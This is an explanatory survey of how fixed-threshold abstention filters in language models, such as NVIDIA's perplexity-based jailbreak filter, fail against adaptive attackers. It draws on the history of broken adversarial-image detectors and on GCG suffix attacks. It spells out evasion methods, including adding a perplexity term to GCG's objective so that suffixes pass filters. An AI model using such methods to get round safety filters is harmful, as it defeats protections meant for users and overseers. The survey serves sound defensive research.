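# Adaptive attackers and fixed-threshold abstention defenses in language models

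## How a fixed threshold decides when a model should not answer

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Companies that offer one to the public want it to decline some prompts, such as requests for help with a crime and questions it would probably get wrong. One common method is to compute a score from each prompt or answer and refuse when the score crosses a threshold that an engineer set in advance. Such rules are cheap to run and easy to explain, but an attacker who knows the rule exists can design an attack to get around it.

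NeMo Guardrails, a software library from NVIDIA, includes such a filter. Before a prompt reaches the chatbot, the library uses GPT-2 Large, a small and old language model, to measure the perplexity of the prompt's start and end. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to the model, and it is low for ordinary prose and high for a jumble of characters. If either part scores above 1845.65, the library treats the prompt as a jailbreak, meaning a user's attempt to get forbidden output, and blocks it. According to *Jailbreak Protection*, the filter's documentation page, 1845.65 is the second-lowest perplexity among 50 prompts that carried machine-generated attack strings, so the rule catches 49 of those 50. It also blocks 0.04 percent of a collection of non-jailbreak prompts.

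In this example, the score is perplexity and the threshold is 1845.65. The calibration set is the sample the engineers used to choose that threshold. Blocking the prompt is a form of abstention, which includes both a model declining in its own words and a filter stopping the prompt or the output.

If a fifty-first attack came from the same source as the other fifty, the chance that it would score below the second-lowest of them would be 2 in 51, or about 4 percent, which would make the filter a good one. But the calculation depends entirely on the attacks sharing a source, and an attacker who has read the documentation has no reason to use the same one.

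### Two reasons to abstain

The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query. It describes a system that checks whether the question has an answer, whether the model is confident in its answer, and whether the question and answer respect human values such as safety and privacy. Completely failing any one of these checks is enough for the system to refuse. The first two checks guard against error and the third against harm. The survey warns that a model's confidence is a poor basis for judging harm, since a model can be certain of an answer that is both correct and dangerous.

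In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) trace abstaining to avoid error to Chow's 1970 proposal that a classifier should decline to classify when it is uncertain. They tested the idea on Meta's Llama 2 models. When they discarded the 5 percent of trivia questions on which the model was most uncertain, its accuracy on the rest rose from 84.4 to 86.0 percent. When they discarded 25 percent, it rose to 92.6 percent. They then applied the same family of uncertainty scores to safety and found that abstaining on uncertain responses removed between 70 and 99 percent of the unsafe ones.

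Those two results support quite different claims, though they look alike. Someone who asks a trivia question isn't trying to make the model confidently wrong, so errors occur at whatever rate the questions happen to produce. An attacker wants the unsafe answer and will reword the request if the first version fails. The attack prompts in the safety experiment came from two existing collections, and nobody wrote them to keep the model's uncertainty low. The experiment is good evidence that uncertainty accompanies unsafe answers on those prompts, but it doesn't show whether this would still hold if attackers tried to keep uncertainty low.

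### Perplexity, entropy and semantic entropy

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every point it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. For a text *x* of *n* tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability of the token at position *t* given everything before it. This is the form that Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, use in an audit of six jailbreak defenses.

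If a model gives the four tokens of a text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386, −1.386 and −2.079, which add up to about −5.545. Dividing by four and dropping the minus sign gives 1.386, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, 4. The text was therefore about as hard for the model to predict as a run of choices among four equally likely tokens. If the last token instead had a probability of one in a million, the perplexity would rise to about 75, still far below NVIDIA's cut-off of 1845.65. To reach the cut-off, a text needs a typical probability of about 1 in 1,846 across all its tokens.

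Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide a short strange passage. If a 20-token attack string with a perplexity of 5,000 is attached to 180 tokens of ordinary prose with a perplexity of 20, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 35. Scoring the ends of the prompt separately, as NVIDIA does, avoids this dilution. So does scoring the prompt in short windows, as Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) did with one of the first perplexity filters in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*.

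A threshold is also meaningful only for the model that produces the scores. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) uses a far simpler scorer, which predicts each token from the single token before it and looks at eight tokens at a time. Its threshold of 38,276 is about twenty times NVIDIA's, but that does not make it twenty times more lenient.

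Whether high or low perplexity is suspicious depends on the kind of attack. NVIDIA's library has a second rule, which divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and blocks the prompt if the result is above 89.79. Unlike the first rule, this one flags long, predictable prompts. In NVIDIA's data the median jailbreak scores 47.32 and the median harmless prompt 2.40, presumably because people wrote many of those jailbreaks by hand, as long and fluent stories or instructions.

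Perplexity scores a text that already exists. Entropy describes how widely the model spreads its probability before it picks a token. Over a vocabulary *V*, the entropy at position *t* is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid x_{<t}) \log P(v \mid x_{<t})$$

If four tokens have a probability of 1/4 each, the entropy is log 4, or about 1.39. If one token has a probability of 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy falls to about 0.17.

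Entropy over tokens has a defect as a measure of doubt about facts. A model that replies "Paris" on one occasion and "It's Paris" on another is spreading its probability over wordings, and its answer has not changed. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by moving the calculation from wordings to meanings. They sample several answers to the same question, ten in most of their experiments. A language model then compares the answers, and two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other. The probability of a group *c* is the sum of the probabilities of the answers *s* in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

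$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

If a company does not reveal its model's probabilities, each group's share of the sampled answers can stand in for its probability. If eight of ten answers share one meaning and the other two share another, the semantic entropy is −(0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2), or about 0.50. It is 0 if all ten answers have the same meaning and about 2.30 if all ten have different meanings.

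Farquhar and colleagues' method targets what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may repeat it in ten samples out of ten and score zero. They say explicitly that their method does not help with such errors.

### Setting the threshold, and what the alarms are worth

The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the system blocks, and the true-positive rate is the share of attacks that it blocks. Lowering a perplexity threshold raises both rates.

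The usual procedure starts from the benign side. To get a false-positive rate of 1 percent, the engineer collects, say, 10,000 benign prompts, scores and sorts them, and puts the threshold between the hundredth-highest score and the next one down. (Conformal calibration attaches a formal guarantee to much the same counting.) In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's researchers chose a 1 percent rate for a perplexity filter, using benign data that they had held back for the purpose, and they regarded even 1 percent as high. The n-gram work is stricter and lets 99.9 percent of natural text through, on the basis of ten million windows of it. (It counts natural text as the "positive" class and so calls this a true-positive rate; in the terms used here it is a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent.)

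This procedure sets the threshold using only benign data, and the true-positive rate is whatever that threshold produces on attacks. A low false-positive rate puts the threshold beyond nearly everything people ordinarily write, so an attacker who can write like an ordinary person can avoid crossing it.

Researchers compare scores without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a random attack scores as more suspicious than a random benign input. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. In work on detecting errors, wrong answers take the place of attacks. Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning, across 30 combinations of task and model. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026)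 tested six detection methods on models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Three of the methods, including semantic entropy, had AUROCs below 0.5, which means they tended to rank correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones. A threshold on such a score would tend to refuse correct answers more often than wrong ones.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still be easy for an attacker to evade. If it scores nine in ten attacks above every benign prompt and the rest below every benign prompt, its AUROC is 0.9, which most papers would report as a good result. But an attacker who works out what the low-scoring attacks have in common gets through every time.

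Even a filter with good rates can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 0.1 percent are attacks, and its filter has a true-positive rate of 95 percent and a false-positive rate of 1 percent. There are 1,000 attacks, and the filter catches 950. There are 999,000 benign prompts, and it blocks 9,990. Of the 10,940 alarms, about 9 percent are real. In general, if π is the share of attacks in the traffic, Bayes' theorem gives

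$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

People tend to ignore π when they estimate such figures, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied the formula to software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even with perfect detection, only two thirds of the alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2 percent at a rate of 1 in 1,000. He concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be, because the person on duty soon learns to ignore it.

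Often no one is monitoring a chatbot filter, and each false alarm leaves a user without an answer. The formula still shows how much the false-positive rate matters. NVIDIA measured a rate of 0.04 percent for its perplexity rule. At that rate, the million prompts would produce about 400 false alarms and 950 true ones, which seems tolerable. NVIDIA's length rule catches 31 percent of jailbreaks and wrongly blocks 7.4 percent of other prompts, so on the same traffic roughly one in 240 of its alarms would be real.

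### What the attacker knows

All these rates describe a filter's behavior on a given set of inputs. A claim about security also needs a threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can observe, and what resources they have.

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can only send inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attackers fall in between; they may, for instance, know a model's design but not its parameters. Some systems return a confidence score with each result, so the attacker can see whether a change to the input helped even a little. Others return only the decision, which for an abstention filter means an answer or a refusal. This gives the attacker less information,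 but the attacker still learns from each refusal which side of the threshold the prompt fell on.

An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defense in mind instead of reusing a fixed list of attacks. NIST also considers the attacker's knowledge, and has the analyst explicitly track which protections the attacker knows about. An attacker can know these protections without knowing the model. For example, NVIDIA publishes its filter's scoring model, rule and default threshold, so anyone can have white-box knowledge of the filter even when the chatbot behind it is secret.

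Cryptographers traditionally follow Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A threshold filter has no equivalent of a key. At most, its operator can keep the threshold secret, and ordinary use gradually reveals it. Google's researchers apply the same reasoning to Gemini, testing their defenses against attacks that take account of them "to avoid security through obscurity". Jain and colleagues consider white-box robustness too high a bar in many settings. They suggest limiting the attacker's computing budget instead, because attacks on text then took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. The budget in their own experiments was 513,000 model evaluations. A threat model can reasonably include the cost of an attack, but that cost changes over time. Two years later,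 Google's researchers spent less than $10 on a highly successful prompt injection attack against Gemini 2.0 Flash with no defenses in place. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email.

Much of this work uses automated attacks. The attacker typically picks a forbidden answer, or the opening of one, and measures how likely the model is to produce it. A program then makes many small changes to some text added to the prompt and keeps those that make the answer more likely. Because the search doesn't favor readable text, the result is usually gibberish, which is why perplexity filters can detect it. Pratap and colleagues cite a measurement in which nearly 90 percent of the strings from one well-known method had a perplexity above 1,000. But the attack doesn't require gibberish, so an attacker who knows about the filter can set the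 program to search for low perplexity as well.

### Four assumptions

The claim "this filter stops attacks" is the conclusion of an argument, and the argument needs four premises.

1. *Separation*: attacks score differently from ordinary traffic. This is false if requests that read like normal prose can do the job, and the perplexity detector that Pratap and colleagues tested on fluent jailbreaks raised no alarm in 3,000 records.
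2. *Binding*: the attacker cannot change the score without losing the attack. This is false if a reworked attack can keep its effect at a harmless-looking score; in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024), researchers who optimized their attack strings against a perplexity filter brought them well below the perplexity of natural prompts.
3. *Stability*: the traffic in use resembles the calibration set. This is false if users or attackers send kinds of text that the set lacked, and NVIDIA warns that both its rules give significantly more false positives on computer code and on languages other than English.
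4. *Isolation*: the whole harm lies in one request, which the attacker tries once. This is false if the attacker can keep trying, or can split a forbidden task into requests that are each permissible and combine the answers, which is known as a decomposition attack.

A true-positive rate from a fixed list of attacks is evidence for separation, but only for the attacks on that list. Testing binding requires attacking the filter itself. Testing stability requires scoring fresh traffic after the filter has gone into use, and testing isolation requires a record of what one person asked over many requests. Pratap and colleagues deliberately chose the easy test, using jailbreaks from public sources that nobody had tuned to any defense. They reasoned that if a defense's premises already fail on off-the-shelf prompts, nobody can claim that it withstands adaptive ones. However, a filter that catches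 every prompt on such a list may still fail against the first new prompt written to evade it.

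## What the failure of detectors for adversarial images showed

Researchers in image recognition met this problem years before anyone used a perplexity filter to protect a chatbot. An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "airplane". In 2013 two groups showed that an attacker can change the pixels of a correctly classified picture so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the network assigns it to a different class. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

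To find an adversarial image, an attacker uses the fact that the network's output changes smoothly with the pixel values. The attacker can therefore compute a gradient, which shows for every pixel at once whether brightening or darkening it would favor the wrong class. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and repeats, often hundreds of times, while keeping the picture close to the original. One common rule for closeness is that no pixel value may move by more than 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. Another limits the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

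Researchers first tried to build networks that classify adversarial images correctly, but most attempts failed. By 2017 many had turned to the seemingly easier task of detecting and rejecting these images. Their detectors applied a threshold to a score computed from the image or from the network's response to it. Like perplexity filters, they relied on adversarial inputs scoring differently from normal ones.

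### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven recent papers. They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know the detector exists and attacks only the classifier. A perfect-knowledge attacker has white-box access to both the classifier and the detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in use and how its owner trained it, but has no access to the trained detector. This attacker trains a substitute on different data and attacks the substitute, relying on adversarial examples often working on more than one network.

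Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers believed, because the designers had tested them on weak attacks. The perfect-knowledge attacker evaded all ten. Five made the attack no harder, three made it slightly harder, and two made a real difference only on simple datasets.

The method behind these results is quite general. To turn a picture *x* into an adversarial example *x′*, the attacker solves

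$$\text{minimize}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(x')$$

The first term keeps the new picture near the original. The function ℓ falls as the network comes to prefer the class the attacker wants, and the constant *c* sets the balance between the two aims. To evade a detector as well, the attacker adds a term for the detector's score:

$$\text{minimize}\quad \lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot\bigl(\ell(x') + \ell_{\text{det}}(x')\bigr)$$

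This new term is positive while the picture looks suspicious to the detector and zero once it looks ordinary. The search that fools the classifier now also lowers the detector's score.

One of the ten detectors measured density. It compared the network's internal representation of a picture with those of training pictures in the same class, and rejected the picture if few of them were nearby. Writing *D* for the density, Carlini and Wagner used

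$$\ell_{\text{det}}(x') = \max\bigl(-\log D(x') - m,\ 0\bigr)$$

where *m* is the median of −log *D* over the training pictures. The term reaches zero when the adversarial example looks more typical of its class than half of the real pictures do. On MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, the attack worked, but the average Euclidean distance from the original rose from 2.05 to 3.81, at which point people begin to notice the changes. An attacker who had only 5 percent of the training data, none of it shared with the defender, did just as well. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, no such effort was necessary. In 80 percent of cases an adversarial example made without any thought of the detector had a higher density than the original photograph.

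The team that built the density detector also built one that measured the network's uncertainty. It ran the network on each picture 30 times, each time switching off a random set of the network's internal units (dropout), and rejected the picture if the predictions varied too much. With a threshold of 0.02, it caught 96 percent of weak attacks on MNIST at a false-positive rate below 1 percent. Against a stronger attack by someone unaware of the detector, it still caught 75 percent on MNIST and 95 percent on CIFAR-10.

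Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on the uncertainty-based detector did badly. The detector still caught 60 percent of the adversarial examples, and they would have reported it as fairly strong if they had stopped there. They traced the problem to their own objective, in which the uncertainty term varied too widely for any single value of *c* to work. They then dropped the uncertainty score and searched for an image that many randomly thinned copies of the network would all put in the same wrong class, because uncertainty is low when the copies agree. This attack succeeded 98 percent of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times larger than usual, though still too small to see, and Carlini and Wagner considered this detector the only one of the ten defenses that they had not completely broken.

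A detector can also be accurate only because of a quirk in the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel had found that adversarial examples differ from natural images in the later principal components, the directions in which the data varies least. This difference exists on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner found that it comes from the image margins, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in natural digits and usually aren't in adversarial examples. An attacker can avoid the difference by leaving the margins unchanged. Carlini and Wagner did not find the difference on CIFAR-10, whose images have no blank margins.

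### Defenses that only hid the gradient

These attacks follow a gradient, so a defense can stop them by spoiling the gradient, even if the adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and looked for it in nine defenses accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to a white-box attacker. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and they circumvented six of those completely and one partially.

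Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, so the network's output moves in jumps and has no useful gradient. Its designers measured 50 percent accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defense to get the network's output, but computed the gradient with a smooth ramp of about the same shape in place of the jumps. This approximate gradient was good enough to bring accuracy down to 0 percent under the same limit on pixel changes. For defenses that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

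One of the seven was a detector, though its designers did not intend it as a defense. It scored a picture by the distribution of distances to its nearest neighbors inside the network. The designers' own adaptive attack never succeeded, which they took as a sign that the score was hard to evade. Athalye and colleagues found that the gradient in that attack pointed toward or away from the current neighbors, which change as the picture changes. They then made adversarial examples that the classifier would get wrong with high confidence, without trying to evade the detector. The detector flagged 3 percent of these as adversarial, compared with 2 percent of untouched pictures.

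Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack failed because of a flaw in the attack itself. For instance, an attacker who may change the picture without limit should succeed every time, since they could replace the picture outright. A success rate below 100 percent in that setting means that the attacker's search is stuck, so it is not evidence that the defense works.

The two defenses that survived both used adversarial training, in which the network is trained to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. The better-known version kept 47 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker could change each pixel by about 8 out of 255. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adversarial training still resists attack but scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and doesn't protect against kinds of change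 not included in training. It also finds no defense that satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

### Thirteen defenses that came with adaptive tests

After these failures, designers began to attack their own defenses. Almost none of the defenses in the 2017 study came with an adaptive attack, about a third did in 2018, and by 2020 nearly all did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defenses from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, using only well-known techniques. The designers of twelve of the defenses replied and confirmed the results.

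Several of the thirteen defenses were detectors. One, by Roth and colleagues, added random noise to a picture and measured how much the network's preference for its chosen class weakened. This score can reveal the usual attacks. Some move the picture just across the border between two classes, so a little noise pushes it back. Others make the network abnormally confident, and noise reduces that confidence. Roth and colleagues reported catching 71.4 percent of attacks.

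To attack an image, Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary picture from another class and searched for a small change to the image that made the network's raw class scores match those of the picture. The classifier misclassified every altered image, and the detector caught 17 percent of them. A version of the detector with ten sources of noise caught only 10 percent, presumably because each of its tests had to be more lenient to keep the overall false-positive rate fixed. When the attackers included the noise in their search, the detection rate fell to zero, below the rate at which the detector rejected normal pictures. This kind of attack works against many detection scores at once because if the network's internal response to an adversarial example matches its response to a real picture, any statistic computed from that response will match too.

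Combining thresholds did not help much either. A detector by Hu and colleagues rejected a picture if noise changed the prediction too much or if pushing the picture into another class took too many steps. Moving a picture away from the borders between classes helps it pass the first test but makes it more likely to fail the second. Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original picture for a point that passed both tests. They usually found one, and on CIFAR-10 they reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0 percent without the detector rejecting anything.

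One defense, in which Yin and colleagues applied adversarial training to the detectors themselves, remained partly effective. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, the new attack cut accuracy from 30 to 11 percent for one version and from 55 to 37 percent for another. Tramèr and colleagues thought it unlikely that a better attack would reduce these figures much further. So detection with adversarial training can provide some robustness, but considerably less than the designers had measured in their own adaptive tests.

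Those tests had been too easy because many designers reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense, or optimized a quantity that didn't quite correspond to a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues also warn that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. Resistance to old attacks is therefore little more than a sanity check, even if those attacks were adaptive when they were new.

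### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

This evidence concerns particular detectors and does not rule out a better one. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a result that applies to every detector. A detector that resists changes up to a distance ε can be converted into a classifier that never abstains and resists changes up to ε/2, though this classifier is too slow to be practical.

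Let *f* be the detector. Given a picture, it returns either a class or the symbol ⊥, which means "rejected". Let *d* be the distance between pictures. The detector is robust on a picture *x* of class *y* at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- *f*(*x*) = *y*, so it accepts the original and classifies it correctly.
- For every *x̂* with *d*(*x*, *x̂*) ≤ ε, *f*(*x̂*) is either *y* or ⊥, so it may reject an altered picture but never accepts one under a wrong class.

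We can now build a classifier *g* that runs the detector on a picture *x̂* and returns the same class as the detector if it returns one. If the detector rejects *x̂*, *g* searches all the pictures within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and returns the class the detector gives that picture. If there are none, *g* returns a guess.

Suppose the detector is robust on *x* at distance ε, and the attacker gives *g* an image *x̂* within ε/2 of *x*. There are two cases.

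1. The detector accepts *x̂*. Since *x̂* is within ε of *x*, the detector can only return *y* or ⊥, and it did not return ⊥. So *g* returns *y*, which is correct.
2. The detector rejects *x̂*. The search cannot come back empty, because the original *x* is itself within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other picture *x′* before it finds *x*, but by the triangle inequality

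$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so *x′* is also within ε of *x*. The detector accepted it, and must therefore have given it the class *y*. Again *g* is correct.

So *g* is right about every altered version of *x* up to distance ε/2 whenever the detector is robust on *x* at ε. If the detector is robust on 90 percent of pictures at ε, then *g* is robust on at least 90 percent at ε/2. The argument resembles the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε.

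The search makes *g* impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 numbers. If each number may move up or down by at most 4, it has nine possible values, and there are about 10 to the power of 2,931 pictures to check. More efficient methods exist, but for a neural network none is guaranteed to find an accepted picture in reasonable time.

Tramèr argues that a classifier nobody can run still has a bearing on real detectors, because there is no known way to turn extra computing time into robustness. The evidence he cites suggests that a shortage of training data limits robust classifiers, and his construction needs no more data than the detector did. A claim about a detector should therefore surprise people as much as the claim about a classifier that it implies, and for classifiers there was a long record to compare with.

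He applied this check to 14 published detectors. In 12 cases the reported results implied a classifier far better than the best one known, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. To get a cautious lower bound on robust accuracy, he subtracted the detector's false-positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error from 100 percent. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a false-positive rate of up to 20 percent, missed up to 19 percent of attacks at a Euclidean distance of 4, and used a classifier with 5 percent ordinary error. Its robust accuracy at distance 4 was therefore at least 56 percent, which implies a classifier with 56 percent robust accuracy at distance 2, where the best known classifier had 10 percent.

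The theorem does not show that any of these detectors fail, because their designers may have made a remarkable discovery, or more computing time may improve robustness after all. But most of the designers had tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke several of the detectors. For defenses with mathematical guarantees, where the reported numbers must be correct, the results for classifiers and detectors agree closely: 39 percent for a classifier at 4/255 and 37 percent for a detector at 8/255.

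### What carries over to text

The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and it is useful only if nearby inputs have the same correct answer. Both conditions hold well enough for images. For text, the number of edits between two strings obeys the triangle inequality but is a poor measure of difference in meaning. "Open the valve" and "Never open the valve" are one word apart, while a good paraphrase may share no words with the original. A guarantee that covers every prompt within ten edits of a known jailbreak would not cover the same request in new words.

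Abstention also plays a different role in language models. An image classifier that rejects an altered picture of a cat avoids a mistake but doesn't give the right answer, which is "cat". When a chatbot rejects a disguised request for help with a crime, the rejection is the right answer. Detecting altered images was supposed to be easier than classifying them correctly, a hope that Tramèr's theorem undermined. The theorem can't be used to dismiss a text filter, because telling harmful requests from harmless ones is the whole problem for jailbreaks, but this also means that detection offers no easier alternative.

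Attackers of language models also have more freedom than attackers of image classifiers. An adversarial image has to stay close to an original, because if the changes turn a cat into a dog, the label "dog" is correct. A jailbreak can be any text that gets the model to produce the forbidden output, such as a story, a long conversation or a string of gibberish.

Text is harder to search than images because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be changed slightly, so a gradient gives only a rough hint about which word to try next. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke twelve language-model defenses. They note that one standard method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce a string of 20 tokens. They also report that algorithms needing little compute found attacks on image models far better than any person could, while expert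 humans routinely outperformed the existing algorithms on language models. Text naturally has something like an obfuscated gradient, so an automated attack may fail because its search was poor rather than because the filter is robust.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that such differences make the problems researchers now study in language models harder to define, solve and evaluate than the "toy" problem of small changes to pictures, which a decade of work has not solved. An image attack succeeds if the class is wrong, but "harmful output" has no formal definition, and defenses are difficult to compare without limits on the attacker. Designers can't systematically search for the worst attack, and they have no precise goal on which to base a principled defense. Researchers usually measure success by asking another language model to judge whether an output is harmful,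 but the judge can be wrong or open to attack itself. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, notes that, in the extreme case, a defense that used the same judge internally and blocked whatever it called unsafe would get a perfect score by definition. Companies also update their models without notice, so a result may be impossible to reproduce a month later.

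Rando and colleagues consider the objection that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than classifying pictures, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not pick the right class. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including a series of innocent-looking questions. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but say that the worst case has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful output under attack. They also concede that the field may look worse because it has moved from an artificial problem to the real one. For scientific work, they advise picking narrower problems with formal definitions, so that progress could at least be measured.

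In one respect, a fixed-threshold filter is much more like the image detectors than their argument suggests. Perplexity and entropy, unlike harm, can be calculated with a formula, so an attacker searching for inputs that pass the filter has as exact a target as Carlini and Wagner had when they attacked the density score.

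## Perplexity filters against attacks written to read fluently

In July 2023 a group led by Andy Zou published GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a program that searches for a string of tokens to attach to a forbidden request so that a model will answer it. The strings were gibberish, and within two months two teams had proposed using perplexity to detect them.

### Gibberish suffixes and false alarms

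Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, ran GCG's published code for 50 hours on one graphics processor and obtained 1,407 prompts with attack strings. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of these prompts and of about 175,000 ordinary ones, which included conversations, comprehension questions and requests for code. Nearly 90 percent of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, a result that Pratap and colleagues cite. Every prompt that Alon and Kamfonas counted as a real attack had a perplexity above 200.

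The ordinary prompts caused more trouble, because some had ten times the perplexity of the attacks. Many of these were very short, and high scores were also common in prompts with code, mathematics, misspellings or words from other languages. A short prompt can score high because the model has little context for predicting the first few words, and there are few later words to bring the average down.

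Attack prompts are fairly long, since each consists of a complete request with a suffix added, so length offered a way to tell them apart from ordinary prompts. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on two numbers, a prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens. They judged it by the F2 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) with the true-positive rate and gives more weight to the latter. The best single perplexity threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2 percent on the test set. The classifier scored 94.2 percent and caught 355 of the 359 suffix attacks.

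The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the same test set. Their perplexity was about the same as that of ordinary text, so anyone who could word a request naturally could already evade the classifier. Perplexity did separate GCG's strings from ordinary text, but Alon and Kamfonas had generated them with GCG's default settings, which do nothing to keep perplexity low. They knew that researchers had used GPT-2 in 2020 to keep adversarial sentences fluent when attacking grammar-analysis software. They wrote that their proposal would not be relevant to an attack that reached the perplexity of human text in this way.

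### One search with two aims

Jain and colleagues tested whether GCG could do this. They attacked five chat models of six to seven billion parameters with 20-token suffixes. One of their filters scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in windows of 10 tokens and blocked it if any window scored too high. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found in AdvBench, a list of plainly worded harmful requests, so both filters passed every request on the list when it had no suffix. With a GCG suffix attached, at most 1 percent got past either filter, although the suffixes succeeded 79 percent of the time on undefended Vicuna and 96 percent on undefended Guanaco.

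They then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter. GCG normally minimizes a single quantity, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$, which falls as the model becomes more likely to begin the forbidden answer. Jain and colleagues added a term for perplexity, much as Carlini and Wagner had added a detector's score when attacking images:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

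The weight α sets how strongly fluency counts in the search. Suppose a token swap lowers the target term by 0.5 but raises the perplexity term by 3. With α at 0.1, the total changes by −0.45 + 0.30 = −0.15, so the swap counts as an improvement. With α at 0.2, the total changes by −0.40 + 0.60 = +0.20, so the swap counts as a step backward. A higher α therefore rules out many of the changes that would have made the attack work.

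At a weight of 0.1, the suffixes almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, which averages a strange passage together with the ordinary request before it. Only about 20 percent passed the windowed filter. This was the largest weight at which the attack still worked. Above it, requests with optimized suffixes did worse than the same requests with no suffix.

Shortening the suffix helped the attacker somewhat, since it leaves less strange text to detect. Suffixes of 10 tokens succeeded 52 percent of the time on average, compared with 32 percent for suffixes of 20 tokens. The 10-token window let through 32 percent of the shorter suffixes and 17 percent of the longer ones. An attack has to pass the filter and also work on the model, so at most 32 percent of the shorter suffixes could have succeeded against this filter.

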